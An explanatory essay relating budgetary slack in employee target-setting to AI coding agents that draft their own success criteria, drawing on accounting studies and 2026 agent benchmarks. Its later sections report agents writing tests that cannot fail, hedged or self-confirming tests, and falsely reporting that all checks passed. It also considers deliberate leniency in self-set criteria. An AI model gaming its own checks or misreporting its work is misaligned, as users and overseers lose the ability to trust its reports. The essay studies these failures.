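# What target-setting by employees teaches about AI agents proposing their own success criteria

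## What is a self-set target, and how does slack get into it?

A self-set target is a standard of performance that comes wholly or partly from the person who has to meet it. Salespeople propose their own quotas, department heads submit the budgets they will run on, and factory managers forecast the output that head office will later hold them to. In management accounting, the branch of accounting that deals with how firms plan and control their operations, this is called participative budgeting. The employee who proposes the target is the subordinate, and the manager who receives the proposal is the superior. A "budget" here can be a number of units to sell, a profit to reach or a cost to stay under, as well as a spending plan.

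AI agents now do something similar. An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a file editor or web browser. Before a coding agent writes a program, it often drafts the conditions the finished program must meet, then works until the program meets them.

### Why a superior asks

A superior may ask a subordinate to propose a target, rather than imposing one, because the subordinate usually knows more. A regional salesperson, for example, has talked to the customers, knows which contracts are about to lapse, and has a fair idea of how many calls a sale takes. Private information is whatever the subordinate knows about the task or their own ability that the superior does not. Stevens (2002), in *The Effects of Reputation and Ethics on Budgetary Slack*, says that planning, coordination and evaluation could improve if this information reached the superior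 without bias.

*Paying People to Lie* (Jensen, 2003) describes a coordination failure at a large beverage company. The vice president of sales in one region forecast demand far below its real level so that the forecast would be easy to beat, and insisted that the figure was accurate. The operations staff planned production around it, and the whole region ran out of the company's core product in the holiday season. Operations needed an accurate forecast, but the vice president was better off with a low one because the bonus was measured against it. The case is an anecdote about an unnamed company, but the same conflict arises wherever a firm uses one figure for both planning and pay.

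In a large firm, asking soon turns into bargaining. Jensen describes a company where the finance and strategy chiefs set a company-wide profit target in mid-May by working backwards from Wall Street analysts' estimates. In early June, the head of each business unit submits a forecast low enough that the unit will very probably meet it, but not so low that it infuriates the chief executive. The forecasts add up to much less than the target. Bargaining over who will absorb the gap takes up July, and better negotiators end up with smaller shares. The board approves the result in November. The unit heads influence their targets but don't have the final say, which is the usual position of a subordinate.

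### Slack in numbers

Suppose a salesperson expects to sell 100 units next quarter. The firm pays a salary plus $10 for every unit sold beyond a target. The salesperson's manager asks for a target, and the salesperson proposes 85. Slack is the gap between what the proposer expects to achieve and the lower target they propose, so here it is 15 units. If sales reach 100 as expected, the salesperson earns a $150 bonus. Proposing 100 would have earned no bonus for the same work.

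Write *S* for the salary, *b* for the bonus per unit, *A* for actual sales and *B* for the target. Then

pay = *S* + *b*(*A* − *B*) if *A* is at least *B*, and pay = *S* otherwise.

Lowering *B* by one unit raises the pay by *b* whenever sales reach the target, and never reduces it. On this formula alone, the best proposal is zero, which would bring in $1,000 for the same 100 units. Accounting researchers call such a rule slack-inducing. Stevens used one in a laboratory experiment that paid students $1.35 a round, plus five cents for every unit they produced beyond the budget they had set themselves.

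Uncertainty makes the low target even more attractive to a cautious person. Suppose the salesperson thinks sales of 90 and 110 are equally likely. With a target of 100, the bonus is either nothing or $100, an average of $50. With a target of 85, it is either $50 or $250, an average of $150, so the salesperson gets a bonus in both cases.

Many firms use a different pay curve that creates the same temptation. In the executive schemes that Jensen describes, the bonus starts when performance reaches about 80 percent of the target and grows until performance reaches about 120 percent. The bonus range is therefore 80 to 120 units for a target of 100, and 68 to 102 for a target of 85. Sales of 100 fall in the middle of the range under the honest target, and almost at the maximum under the padded one.

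For costs the direction reverses. A department head who expects to spend $200,000 and requests $230,000 has built in $30,000 of slack.

Slack is measured against what the proposer expected at the time, not against the eventual result. A salesperson who proposed 85, sincerely expecting to sell that many, and then sold 100 made a poor forecast but did not build in slack. The superior sees the proposal and later the result but cannot infer the expectation from either, so slack is hard to prove in any single case. This will matter again for AI agents, where it is less obvious what "expects" should mean.

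### The three conditions

Slack of this kind depends on private information, a reward tied to the target, and influence over the target. If the salesperson's superior knew the territory equally well, they would recognise 85 as low and could answer with 100. If the firm paid $10 for every unit sold, whatever the target, proposing 85 would gain the salesperson nothing. And if head office set the quota without consulting anyone, the salesperson would have no chance to propose a low one.

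These conditions all come in degrees. Stevens varied private information by changing what the manager saw about different groups of students. For one group, the manager saw the previous round's output and the new budget; for another, only the new budget; and for the last, nothing. Influence ranges from being consulted to proposing a target that the superior must accept, as Stevens's manager had to. The reward can be money, promotion or the satisfaction of meeting a preset goal. Jensen cites work by Schweitzer and colleagues indicating that this satisfaction is enough to produce gaming even when no pay depends on the goal. A superior who raises the difficulty of next year's target after a good result also gives the subordinate a reason to hold back performance, which accountants call the ratchet effect.

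In practice, the conditions tend to occur together. Shields and colleagues surveyed the corporate controllers of Standard and Poor's 500 companies and found that participative budgeting was more common where there was more information asymmetry, meaning that one side knows more than the other. Budget-based incentives were also more common where budgeting was participative. The survey can't establish causation, but the pattern makes sense, because firms ask for targets where they lack knowledge and, once they have a target, are inclined to base pay on it. The firms that most need their subordinates' knowledge therefore also tend to give them the most reason to propose easy targets.

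None of this forces anyone to understate. The conditions make slack profitable and possible, and people differ in what they do with that.

### When an AI agent defines "done"

Now take a small firm that asks a coding agent to build a file-import tool, a program that loads customer records from spreadsheet files into a database. The firm gives no further detail. The agent begins by writing acceptance criteria, the conditions that work must meet to count as done, which programmers often express as automated tests:

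- The tool imports a file of 10,000 rows in under five minutes.
- At least 95 percent of the rows reach the database unchanged.
- When a file lacks a required column, the tool rejects the file and names the column.

The agent then builds the tool, runs its tests and reports that everything passes.

These criteria can be too easy in two ways. First, a threshold can be too low. The 95 percent figure allows 500 of 10,000 records to go missing or arrive damaged. If the agent could readily have built a tool that spoils only ten, the criterion has the same flaw as the salesperson's 85, which measures the right quantity but is set below what the proposer can do. Second, a requirement can be missing, so that a tool with a perfect score on every test is still unfit for use. The list doesn't cover duplicates, so a customer who appears in two files may get two records and, a month later, two invoices.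 It also doesn't cover an import that breaks off halfway.

A low threshold is easier for a reader to catch than a missing requirement. A reader who knows roughly what import tools achieve will see "95 percent" on the list and object. If the list leaves out duplicates, the reader has to think of them unprompted, which takes some knowledge of the firm's data and some imagination. Omitting a requirement is formally the same as setting its threshold at zero, but the omission is harder to notice because the zero isn't written down. A manager would quickly question a salesperson who proposed a target of zero.

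The parallel with budgets is weaker here because the author of acceptance criteria also chooses what to measure. A sales budget is one number in a unit that both sides already know. The firm decided long ago to count units sold, and the salesperson influences only how many. The salesperson's subtraction still works for a threshold, giving an answer in percentage points, but it doesn't work for an omission. A list without a rule for duplicates doesn't fall short by any particular number of units, and the damage depends on how many duplicates turn up and what the firm does with its records.

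An agent may also omit a criterion innocently. It may have produced no rule for duplicates because the request never mentioned them. Under the accounting definition this isn't slack, just as the salesperson's poor forecast wasn't, although the firm ends up with the same bad tool. "Too easy" is therefore the broader description of an agent's criteria, and "slack" applies only when the agent's own estimate of how well it would do was higher than the target it proposed.

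### How coding agents draft criteria in practice

Toolmakers now build this drafting step into their products. *Requirements-First Workflow* (updated June 2026), a documentation page for Amazon's coding tool Kiro, describes a process in which the user types a short request and Kiro generates a requirements file. The file contains acceptance criteria in a fixed pattern (when X happens, the system shall do Y), along with edge cases and error handling. The user reviews the file for completeness, adds any missing scenarios and confirms it before Kiro moves on to a design, a list of tasks and the code. GitHub's *Spec-driven development with AI* (2025) divides the labour in the same way for Spec Kit, an open-source toolkit: "The AI generates the artifacts; you ensure they're right." Both toolmakers ask the user to look for what the AI left out, so they evidently consider missing requirements a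 normal hazard and expect the user to catch them.

Anthropic's course page *Claude Code plan mode as the default starting point* teaches a workflow in which Claude, the company's model, reads the existing code and then writes a plan. The plan names the files to alter, the order of work and the tests that will prove the change works. An engineer questions and corrects the plan, and Claude cannot edit anything until the engineer accepts it. For larger features, Anthropic's *best practices* for the same tool recommend that Claude interview the user and write the specification itself. They also suggest having one Claude write the tests and another write code to pass them.

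OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can work with less supervision. OpenAI's *Prompting* explains that in Codex's goal mode, the text of the goal is both the opening instruction and the completion criteria, and that a user who finds the goal hard to define can ask Codex to interview them and draft one. OpenAI's *Follow a goal* adds that after a conversation about what to build, the user can ask Codex to set the goal directly and start. Codex may then work for many hours, and it stops when it is confident it has met the stopping condition. If a user takes both options, the same system drafts the criteria, does the work and decides when the work is finished.

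In other systems, a second model judges the work. Anthropic's *Define outcomes* describes a service in which a separate grader checks the agent's output against a rubric, a written list of scoring criteria, and sends it back for revision if it falls short. The user supplies the rubric, but can ask Claude to derive one from an example of good work. With the goal command in Claude Code, a separate evaluator likewise decides whether the work is complete. An evaluator here means a model or person, other than the one doing the work, that checks the work or its criteria. In one experimental system at Anthropic, a second model also reviewed the criteria before the first wrote any code.

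A separate grader does not fix a defective list of criteria, however. *Define outcomes* gives "The CSV contains a price column with numeric values" as a good example of an explicit criterion (a CSV is a plain-text spreadsheet file). The criterion is easy to check, but a file in which every price is zero would satisfy it.

All of these pages are instructions from the companies that make the tools. They show that agents routinely draft criteria and that someone can object, but not how carefully users read what they approve.

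Of the three conditions, influence over the target clearly holds for these agents. The other two are less certain. An agent that has just read a firm's entire codebase has information that the user lacks, but it may be a poor judge of its own ability, which is what the salesperson knows best. The agent receives no bonus, but its run ends when its criteria pass, and developers commonly train such models by rewarding passed tests. Those rewards may or may not affect an agent the way a bonus affects a salesperson.

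Firms have tried to limit slack by using payment rules that favour honest proposals, having proposals reviewed by someone who can refuse them, having the same two people deal with each other repeatedly, and relying on the subordinate's honesty. Before using any of these controls for AI agents, we need to check which condition it acts on and whether that condition holds for an AI agent.

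## What do firms gain and lose when employees help set their targets?

Accounting researchers first took up employee participation as a remedy for the harm that budgets do. *Budgeting Research* (Covaleski, Evans and colleagues, 2007) traces the idea to a 1952 field study of that harm by Chris Argyris. Practitioners still make much the same complaints: budgets make a firm rigid, discourage cooperation, invite gaming and sap motivation. Argyris proposed letting employees help set the budget, on the theory that people accept goals they helped set. But Schiff and Lewin (1970) pointed out that an easy budget serves a manager's personal goals better than a demanding one, so a manager who gains influence over the budget will probably use it to get an easy one.

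### The evidence that people pad

In Onsi (1973), 80 percent of the middle managers asked said they bargained for slack, or padding, in their budgets. Top managers said they had at least a "ballpark" idea of how much slack the budgets held.

Findings of this kind depend on what managers will admit. Young (1985) instead ran a laboratory experiment in which participants chose the work standard their performance would later be measured against. Researchers can measure slack fairly directly in a laboratory because they see what each participant can produce. Participants chose standards below what they could do, and the more risk-averse ones left a wider margin.

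Young also compared people whose capability the manager knew with people who kept that information to themselves. The first group was expected to pad less, because social pressure should make people feel awkward about claiming less than their boss knows they can do. The slack of the two groups did not differ significantly. One null result doesn't show that private information is irrelevant, and Chow, Cooper and Waller (1988) went on to study it in combination with different payment rules. But the result is consistent with what Onsi heard from top managers, whose budgets still contained slack even though they had a fair idea of it. A superior's knowledge of padding doesn't remove it unless the superior acts on that knowledge or the subordinate minds being seen.

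Experiments like Young's are good at establishing causes, because the researcher changes one condition and holds the rest constant, but they are much less useful for estimating how large slack is in a real firm. Many of them use students, who play for small sums over a short session, have no career at stake and will never need the manager's goodwill. Some slack is also almost inevitable when the payment rule rewards a low standard and nobody can refuse that standard. The more interesting result is that people usually take less slack than they could, and later experiments link this restraint to honesty.

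Surveys of working managers give less clear results. Merchant (1985), in *Budgeting and the propensity to create budgetary slack*, found that managers were, as expected, more inclined to add slack when they had to meet a tight budget. More surprisingly, managers who participated more in budgeting were less inclined to add it. Lukka (1988), in *Budgetary biasing in organizations*, reasoned by contrast that a large role in budgeting gives managers an opportunity to add slack that a small role denies them.

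Dunk (1993) surveyed managers and found that more participation in setting their budgets went with less slack when they knew much more than their superiors and their superiors relied heavily on the budget in judging them. Slack should have been greatest among these highly involved managers, because they met all three conditions for it (influence, private information and a reward tied to the target).

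### Why the studies disagree

Participation in budgeting gives subordinates a chance to understate what they can achieve, which tends to increase slack. It also tends to reduce slack, because what subordinates say during budgeting narrows the range of figures their superior will believe.

Suppose a salesperson expects to sell 100 units, and the manager, who has only last year's results, would believe any figure from 80 upwards. A salesperson who wants an easy quarter proposes 80. Now suppose that during a month of budget talks, the salesperson has to mention a newly renewed contract worth 12 units because the delivery team needs to staff it. The manager will no longer believe any figure below 92. The slack in the target falls from 20 units to 8, even though the salesperson still wants an easy target and has as much say in setting it as before.

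*The Intervening Effect of Information Asymmetry on Budget Participation and Segment Slack* (2007) reports evidence of this pattern. Managers who took part in budgeting revealed private information, which narrowed the knowledge gap between them and their superiors and reduced slack. This indirect effect offset another effect of participation that increased slack. Studies that measure only the total effect can therefore get positive, negative or near-zero results, depending on the relative strength of the two effects in the firms they cover.

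The results also depend on the research method. In a typical laboratory experiment, "participation" means typing a number into a form. The subordinate doesn't discuss contracts or staffing, so the superior learns only the number, and participation is mostly a chance for the subordinate to propose an easy target. In the firms that surveys cover, participation can mean weeks of meetings. These activities are so different that it would be surprising if experiments and surveys agreed.

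Govindarajan (1986) found that more participation reduced the inclination to create slack when a firm's environment was highly uncertain, but not when it was stable. This would make sense if participation helps by giving the superior information, because in a stable market the superior can extrapolate from last year and has less to learn. Managers may also value having a say in the budget and hesitate to risk losing it by padding so heavily that someone notices. Some survey evidence suggests that managers who consider the process fair and trust their superior become more committed to the budget, and that committed managers are less inclined to pad it. In that research, participation had no significant direct effect on slack once the model included fairness and commitment.

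Asking employees to help set their targets can therefore increase slack, but it doesn't always. How much a firm loses to slack depends largely on whether employees only submit a figure or also have to explain it.

### A bonus plan in 61 stores

*An Empirical Examination of Goals and Performance-to-Goal* (Anderson, Dekker and Sedatole, 2010) uses actual sales and sales goals for 61 stores of an American retailer over 10 quarters. Unlike questionnaires, these figures can show what happens to the targets themselves. During that period, the firm introduced a performance bonus and let managers help set the goals that determined it.

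After the plan began, goals were lower but predicted a store's later sales more accurately than the old ones had. A firm might reasonably accept less ambitious goals in return for figures it can plan around. Anderson and colleagues found that the accuracy came partly from new information in the goals, which is the purpose of participation, and partly from managers who had begun "meeting but not beating" them.

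That second source can make a padded goal look like a good forecast. Suppose a store could sell 105 units but has a goal of 95. If the manager pushes for every sale, the goal is off by 10. If the manager eases off once the bonus is safe, or holds some orders over to next quarter, and the store reports 96, the goal is off by only 1. A firm that judges its targets only by how closely results match them would count the second outcome as a success, even though the store performed worse.

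The store managers had a reason to stop once they reached the goal. In the quarters after the plan began, a store's previous performance helped explain its next goal, so a very good quarter could lead to a harder goal later (the ratchet effect). Anderson and colleagues also found that goal levels varied with the store's manager but not with the supervisor who oversaw it, so supervisors seem to have had little influence on the goals. The differences among managers were related to how much each stood to gain from further effort to build slack into the goals.

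The study covers only one firm, whose goals and bonus plan changed together, so the figures don't show what participation would have done without the bonus. The researchers also couldn't observe what each manager privately expected to sell. Even so, the study shows both the gain and the loss in the same set of numbers, which few others do.

### Do people perform better against targets they helped to set?

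Argyris hoped for better performance more than better forecasts, and the dozens of surveys on performance disagree. Derfuss (2009), in *The Relationship of Budgetary Participation and Reliance on Accounting Performance Measures*, suggested that they disagree because many have small samples, whose results vary widely around the true value even when every researcher is measuring the same thing. A meta-analysis pools the results of many studies to average out some of that variation.

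Derfuss (2016), in *Reconsidering the participative budgeting–performance relation*, found a positive relation overall between participative budgeting and performance. The relation held across settings for individual managers, departments and budgets, but for whole organisations it varied too much between settings for Derfuss to generalise. The result for managers also needs some care, because its size depended on whether the study used objective measures or self-ratings, on the type of self-rating, and on whether the sample came from the private or the public sector.

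The link between participation and performance may also vary by country. *A best evidence synthesis on the link between budgetary participation and managerial performance* found a significant positive link in American and Taiwanese surveys, though the American samples were varied, and a negative but non-significant link in Australian surveys.

There is good reason to be wary of studies that rely on self-ratings. *Managerial levels and the effects of budgetary participation on managers* is a typical example. It found that managers who reported more participation also reported better performance and higher job satisfaction. It acknowledged that these were all self-reports, and that managers who enrol in executive courses may differ from the rest. When the same people rate both how much say they had and how well they did, the two can correlate just because cheerful people rate both highly. In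 an experiment by Nouri and Kyj (2008), the feedback people received about their performance changed how much they believed they had participated. So when successful managers report a large say in their budgets, this may be partly because success has changed how they remember it. Superiors may also consult their best people more.

Surveys remain useful for studying what experiments can't, such as how managers with years in a job view their budgets and which practices occur together. But they can't show that inviting a particular manager to set a target would improve that manager's performance.

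If the gain is real, one possible source is that people learn what their job requires. *The Role of Information or The Information from Roles?* (2021) combined 60 studies and found that role clarity, a clear understanding of one's duties, linked participative budgeting to managers' performance. On this account, participation gives useful information to subordinates as well as their superiors. For example, a department head who spends three weeks negotiating a budget learns the firm's priorities for the year.

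Fairness is another possible reason to let employees help set targets. Kyj and Parker (2008), in *Antecedents of Budget Participation*, surveyed managers and supervisors about why superiors invite participation. Supportive leaders invited more participation, and so did superiors who used the budget to evaluate people, apparently because it seems unfair to judge people by a target they had no say in. The superior may therefore gain something even if the subordinate reveals no information.

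Commitment is the mechanism Argyris had in mind. *The Effects of Reward Type on Employee Goal Setting*, which concerns a workplace programme where employees selected their own performance goals, treats commitment to a goal and the goal's difficulty as separate ways a reward might affect performance. The distinction matters when employees set their own targets, because a firm gains little from their commitment to easy goals.

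Shields and colleagues found that budget-based incentives, which tend to accompany participation, were associated with better firm-wide performance. This links participation to performance only indirectly, through a chain of correlations, and ties the benefit to the pay. Derfuss's meta-analysis also found an uneven relationship between participation and organisational performance, so it would be rash to promise a firm higher profits from letting employees set their own targets.

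### When the superior wants the slack

Many superiors choose to allow slack, though this section has so far counted it as a loss. Merchant and Manzoni (1989) studied 54 profit centres (units that answer for their own profit) in 12 corporations and found that most annual budget targets were ones the unit could expect to reach eight or nine years out of ten.

A target meant to be met eight or nine times in ten has to be below the expected result. If a salesperson's results follow a bell curve with a mean of 100 units and a standard deviation of 10, sales will reach 92 about eight times in ten and 87 about nine times in ten. A superior who wants that reliability must therefore set the target between 87 and 92. Slack is the expected result minus the target, so this target includes 8 to 13 units of slack even if no one has deceived anyone.

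Managers gave Merchant and Manzoni sensible reasons for setting targets that units will probably hit. Head office adds up the units' budgets to predict the company's earnings, and if each target has an even chance of being missed, the total is a poor basis for a promise to investors. Units also hire and spend in line with the revenue in their budgets, which is painful to undo if the revenue doesn't arrive. When most units hit their targets, senior managers can focus on the few that miss. And a manager who has lost all hope of a bonus by March may do something foolish in the remaining nine months. Consistent with that last worry, Fukushima and Yamada (2023) found that managers who considered their budget targets excessively hard were more inclined towards unethical ways of meeting them.

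Davila and Wouters (2005) described a company that explicitly built slack into its budgets. Managers usually have to do more than meet a budget, and strict pressure on costs can crowd out goals such as quality or service that the budget doesn't measure. The company therefore knowingly allowed more slack when those other goals would otherwise have suffered.

These cases differ from that of the beverage company that ran out of stock in whether the superior knows the real expectation. If the salesperson says "I expect 100, and I'd like you to judge me against 90," operations can make 100 units and the salesperson can worry less about missing the target. If the salesperson expects 100 but says "I expect 90," operations makes 90. The target is the same, but the firm has lost the information it asked for. A false forecast is therefore much harder to defend than an easy target, which can be worth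 having. Onsi's top managers fall somewhere in between, since a superior with a rough idea of the slack can correct for it only roughly.

### Jensen's objection

Jensen would say this tolerance is the problem. Once managers know their superiors expect padding, they pad more, and superiors who suspect it exaggerate in return. A salesperson who expects sales of 100 says 85, a manager who also expects 100 insists on 115, and the target they settle on reflects their skill at haggling. On this view, the lying also spreads, because people who learn to misstate budgets to advance their careers carry the habit into the rest of their work.

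Managers keep gaming the target after it is set. Jensen describes a heavy-equipment manufacturer whose managers shipped unfinished machines from England to the Netherlands to book the sales in time for their bonuses, then finished assembling them there at much greater cost. At another company, a division had to redesign a product for security reasons, and for five years it cited the project to argue for a lower target. Head office refused each year, and the division never started the work. In 1998 it lost $30 million to fraud, about half of which the redesign could have prevented.

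Jensen's cure is to take the target out of the pay formula. If *S* is a salary, *c* a fixed rate and *A* actual sales, then

pay = *S* + *cA*.

The formula doesn't include a budget figure, so misstating the budget doesn't raise anyone's pay, and managers have no threshold to reach by shipping half-built machines. Firms can still use budgets for planning. But someone has to set *S* and *c*, and a salesperson who expects that negotiation to depend on how much the territory can yield again has a reason to hide that information.

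Jensen believes that changing the present system could sometimes raise productivity by 50 to 100 percent, but he concedes that the evidence on the system's costs "is not extensive". Anecdotes are weak support for such a large estimate. The mechanism he describes has better support. At Anderson's retailer, goals fell and managers stopped once they had met them, as Jensen would predict. But the goals also incorporated new information, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that such systems simply destroy information.

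Libby and Lindsay (2010) surveyed North American companies and found that 80 percent used budgets for control, and that 94 percent of those had no plans to stop. Most respondents thought their budgets were worthwhile. This doesn't refute Jensen, who objects to tying pay to budgets, not to budgets themselves. But it does suggest that the companies that bear the losses from gaming don't regard them as ruinous.

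Economists tend to read such persistence as a sign of hidden benefits. According to Covaleski and colleagues, Demski and Feltham (1978) began with the costs that psychologists had documented and asked which offsetting benefits might explain why budget-based evaluation was so common. Sociologists argue instead that budgets persist because they make decisions look rational, and therefore legitimate, whether or not the decisions improve. Jensen's observation that a company without a budgeting system risks a reputation for bad management fits this account. Several large firms have given up budgets despite that risk, including Sweden's Handelsbanken in 1970.

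Firms may also keep the practice because they can't see what it costs, since hidden slack doesn't appear in the accounts. A store that sells 96 against a goal of 95 looks well run, and nobody records the 105 it could have sold. The survival of self-set targets shows that firms can live with them, but it doesn't show that the gains exceed the losses.

### Which of these gains an AI agent could bring

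The information gain could plausibly carry over to AI agents. A coding agent that has read a firm's old spreadsheets may notice that some lack a postcode column or use two date formats. If it drafts a criterion about either problem, the user learns of the problem before anyone builds the tool. The agent can also learn from the user, much as a department head comes out of budgeting with a clearer idea of the job. If the user reads a draft criterion and objects that a customer may legitimately appear twice, the agent learns something the original request left out.

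As with budgets, the size of this gain should depend on how much the proposer has to explain. A criterion such as "at least 95 percent of the rows reach the database unchanged" gives the user a number without a reason for it. If the agent adds that it expects about 99.9 percent and has left a margin for damaged files, the user can see the slack and decide whether to allow it. This requires the agent to estimate its own performance reasonably well.

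A gain in commitment is much more doubtful for agents. For employees, commitment means roughly that they care more about a goal because they chose it. An agent receives its criteria as text, and the text is the same whether the agent or the user wrote it. An agent might still pursue its own criteria more persistently, perhaps because it words them in a way it can follow easily. To test this, one could give the same list to two copies of an agent, only one of which had drafted it, and compare their work. The fairness benefit doesn't carry over to agents for a similar reason, unless they resent targets they had no say in.

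"Meeting but not beating" does not depend on that assumption. The retailer's managers stopped at the goal because of their bonus and the next goal they would be set. An agent told to work until its criteria pass will stop there without either incentive, so any slack in the criteria can carry over into the finished tool.

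## How good are the success criteria that AI agents write for their own work?

AI agents often write poor success criteria for their own work. In a large benchmark from 2026, no agent wrote a fully adequate test for more than 36 percent of the requirements it received, although the better agents' tests usually ran and passed. But a weak test doesn't prove that an agent deliberately set itself an easy target, since it may have misunderstood the job or never thought of what it failed to test.

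### Four causes of a weak criterion

The import tool's rule was that at least 95 percent of rows must reach the database unchanged. The agent may have been deliberately lenient, expecting to get 99.9 percent of rows right and writing 95 to be sure of passing. Of the four causes, only deliberate leniency is slack in the accounting sense.

Recognising deliberate leniency requires an estimate of how well the agent expected to do. For an AI model, the most practical estimate is probably the forecast it gives when nothing depends on the answer. Deliberate leniency should also vary with who has to meet the criteria. If an agent works from the same request but writes stricter tests for another agent's tool than for its own, a lack of skill can't explain the difference.

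An agent can also build the same misreading into both its work and its test. Suppose the firm's files put the day before the month and the agent assumes the reverse. The tool then stores 03/04 as 4 March instead of 3 April, and the tool passes the agent's test because the test expects 4 March. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) describes this as code and tests that match each other but not the specification. The agent's test would reject a correct program, which distinguishes it from a test that is merely lenient.

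Omission is simpler, because the agent just never thought of duplicate customers and so wrote no test for them. If someone mentions duplicates and the agent immediately writes a sensible test, omission is the likely explanation. The program may still be correct without the test. In an experiment by Sion and April, the builder's programs were correct, but its tests missed planted faults that a separate verifier caught.

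Overconfidence about the result weakens an agent's criteria by making further checks seem unnecessary. An agent that is sure its import works may test it on only one small, clean file. The sign of overconfidence is a forecast well above the agent's real success rate, even when a high forecast brings it no advantage. On a numerical target, overconfidence has the opposite effect to slack, since a salesperson who sincerely expects 130 sales but can make only 100 will propose a target that is too hard.

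### How weak are the tests?

The 36 percent figure comes from Qi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Behaviorally Adequate Test Generation from Software Requirements*. They collected 5,086 requirements from eight open-source projects whose developers had written each requirement in structured plain language and paired it with a working test. They gave agents a requirement, the names of relevant functions and a copy of the project without the code that fulfils the requirement. The agents had to write a test before seeing that code, much as agents do when they draft acceptance criteria.

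The researchers ran each test on the complete program, which a correct test should pass. They then ran the passing tests on mutants, copies of the program with one small planted fault each, such as a reversed comparison. To count as adequate, a test had to pass on the complete program and catch every mutant that the developers' own test caught.

They compared eight combinations of agent software, model and reasoning setting on 2,051 of the requirements. The combination with the most passing tests, OpenAI's Codex running the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, produced a passing test for 82.8 percent of requirements and an adequate one for 33.8 percent. The standard for adequacy is strict, because a test must catch every relevant mutant (a version of the code with a deliberate fault). This agent's passing tests caught 91 percent of relevant mutants on average, and if catching 95 percent were enough,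 the 33.8 percent would rise to 53.9 percent. Most of its inadequate tests ran the faulty code but checked too little to detect the fault.

Qi and colleagues examined 200 inadequate tests from five of the combinations. In each combination, 90 to 99 percent of the failures arose where the requirement left out the starting conditions or part of the expected result. In one project, the requirements named a few fields of a server's response, whereas the developers' tests compared the whole response. When a researcher reworded 17 such requirements to state that the whole response must match, one agent's adequate tests rose from 2 to 14, as one would expect if the omissions had caused the failures. The requirements aren't entirely at fault, though, because in 120 of the 200 cases the missing information was in files the agent could have opened.

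Another 10 percent of the leading agent's inadequate tests had fallbacks that let them pass whatever the program did, which the researchers call hedging. The agents knew their tests would later run against a program they couldn't see, so hedging made a pass more likely. Hedging is the closest thing to leniency in the study, though an agent might also hedge because it was unsure how the hidden program worked.

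The agents in this benchmark were testing other people's programs, so an easy test didn't make their own work look better. Their results show roughly how weak tests can be when an agent gains little from making them easy. But the comparison favours the developers, who knew things about their projects that the requirements didn't mention. Some of the "inadequate" tests may be fair readings of a vague requirement.

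*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared six models on the same 500 problems, each a reported issue in a real Python project. The agents could write their own tests, but the benchmark's tests decided whether a repair succeeded. GPT-5.2 wrote new test files in 2.4 percent of its attempts and solved 71.8 percent of the problems, while Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them in 97.6 percent of its attempts and solved 63.4 percent.

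Models differ in many ways besides their testing habits, so the researchers also changed the instructions for four of them.

| Model | New instruction | Solved before (of 500) | Solved after (of 500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write at least one test file | 359 | 359 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write at least one test file | 371 | 366 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no new test files | 317 | 304 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no new test files | 300 | 291 |

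None of these differences is statistically significant, but that doesn't show the tests are useless. Even when discouraged from writing tests, Kimi K2 Thinking wrote test files for about 30 percent of the problems, which dilutes the comparison. The data are also compatible with a loss of as much as 6.4 percentage points from discouraging tests, and Chen and colleagues say the results don't establish that agents work equally well without them. Still, if the tests made a large difference to the quality of the work, the effect should have been clearer.

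The content of the test files helps to explain why it didn't. Most of the statements the researchers counted displayed a value for the agent to look at, and far fewer checked a value against a condition. On problems it solved, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote about 20 statements that displayed a value and 5 that checked one. Many of these "tests" help the agent observe what its code is doing more than they set a target for the code to meet.

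The agents' own tests also did little to separate good repairs from bad ones. An average of 21 percent of test runs ended in an error on problems the agents failed to solve, compared with 20 percent on problems they solved. These figures are a crude measure because they include early runs and errors unrelated to the repair. Still, an agent with good tests should see more failures when its repair is wrong.

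Some tests that agents write for their own work can't detect faults. In *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had an AI judge check agents' transcripts from 36 hard computing tasks for 28 bad practices. One was relying on tests that cannot fail, such as a check that only confirms an output file exists. The judge found this in 18 percent of attempts by the model K2-Horizon and 58 percent of attempts by the smaller Qwen3.6.

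Another item is copying a test's expected values from the program's own output, which the judge found in 12 and 10 percent of attempts respectively. Suppose the import tool reads a balance of 1,200 as 1 because it stops at the comma. The agent runs the tool, sees 1, and writes a test that expects 1. The test will pass while the bug remains and fail if someone fixes it.

These rates come from only 36 attempts per model. They probably exceed the rates on ordinary work, because the tasks were chosen for having defeated K2-Horizon at least once. The judge recorded what the agents did but not why. But Qwen3.6, which solves far fewer of the benchmark's tasks, relied far more often on tests that cannot fail and left requirements untested in 68 percent of attempts, against 21 percent for K2-Horizon. Poor testing skill is a more natural explanation for this than agents mainly seeking an easy pass,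 since it would be odd for the less capable model to be so much better at getting one.

### A test that passes and the requirement it misses

One of those tasks asked for a program that reorganises a large collection of text into new folders, with at most 30 files or folders in any directory. In three out of four attempts, Qwen3.6 wrote a program that divided the text among 330 folders, known as shards, and put them all in one output directory. It then checked its work roughly like this:

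```
for each shard in the output directory:
    check that the shard holds at most 30 files
```

Every shard passed, and the agent submitted the program. It failed the benchmark's test because the limit also applied to the output directory, which held 330 folders, eleven times the number allowed. The agent could have met the requirement with 11 folders of 30 shards each. A test that counted the contents of the output directory as well as every folder below it would have caught the mistake.

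The agent set its threshold at 30, exactly as the task required, so the number wasn't lenient. The agent may have read "each directory" as "each shard" and built both the program and the test on that misreading. Or it may have understood the rule and forgotten the outermost directory. The finished test would look the same either way, but asking the agent whether the limit applies to the output directory could distinguish the two, since an agent that had only forgotten would say yes. The agent probably wasn't lenient on purpose, because its own test didn't decide the result and the mistake made it fail the task.

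In a second, clearer case, the task required a report that labelled conflicting values source_a, source_b and source_c. In one attempt, the agent labelled them a, b and c, checked the report against its own labels, and said that all checks had passed. The benchmark's test stopped because the report had no source_a label.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for failures that appear only when software features are used together. In each of its 30 tasks, an agent must write a piece of software, ranging from a small file reader to an operating-system kernel. The agent receives a full specification and visible tests that check features individually. Held-out tests, which the agent never sees, check the same features in combination. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group results, while a held-out test does both in one query.

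If *v* is the share of visible tests that the program passes and *h* the share of held-out tests, then

gap = *v* − *h*.

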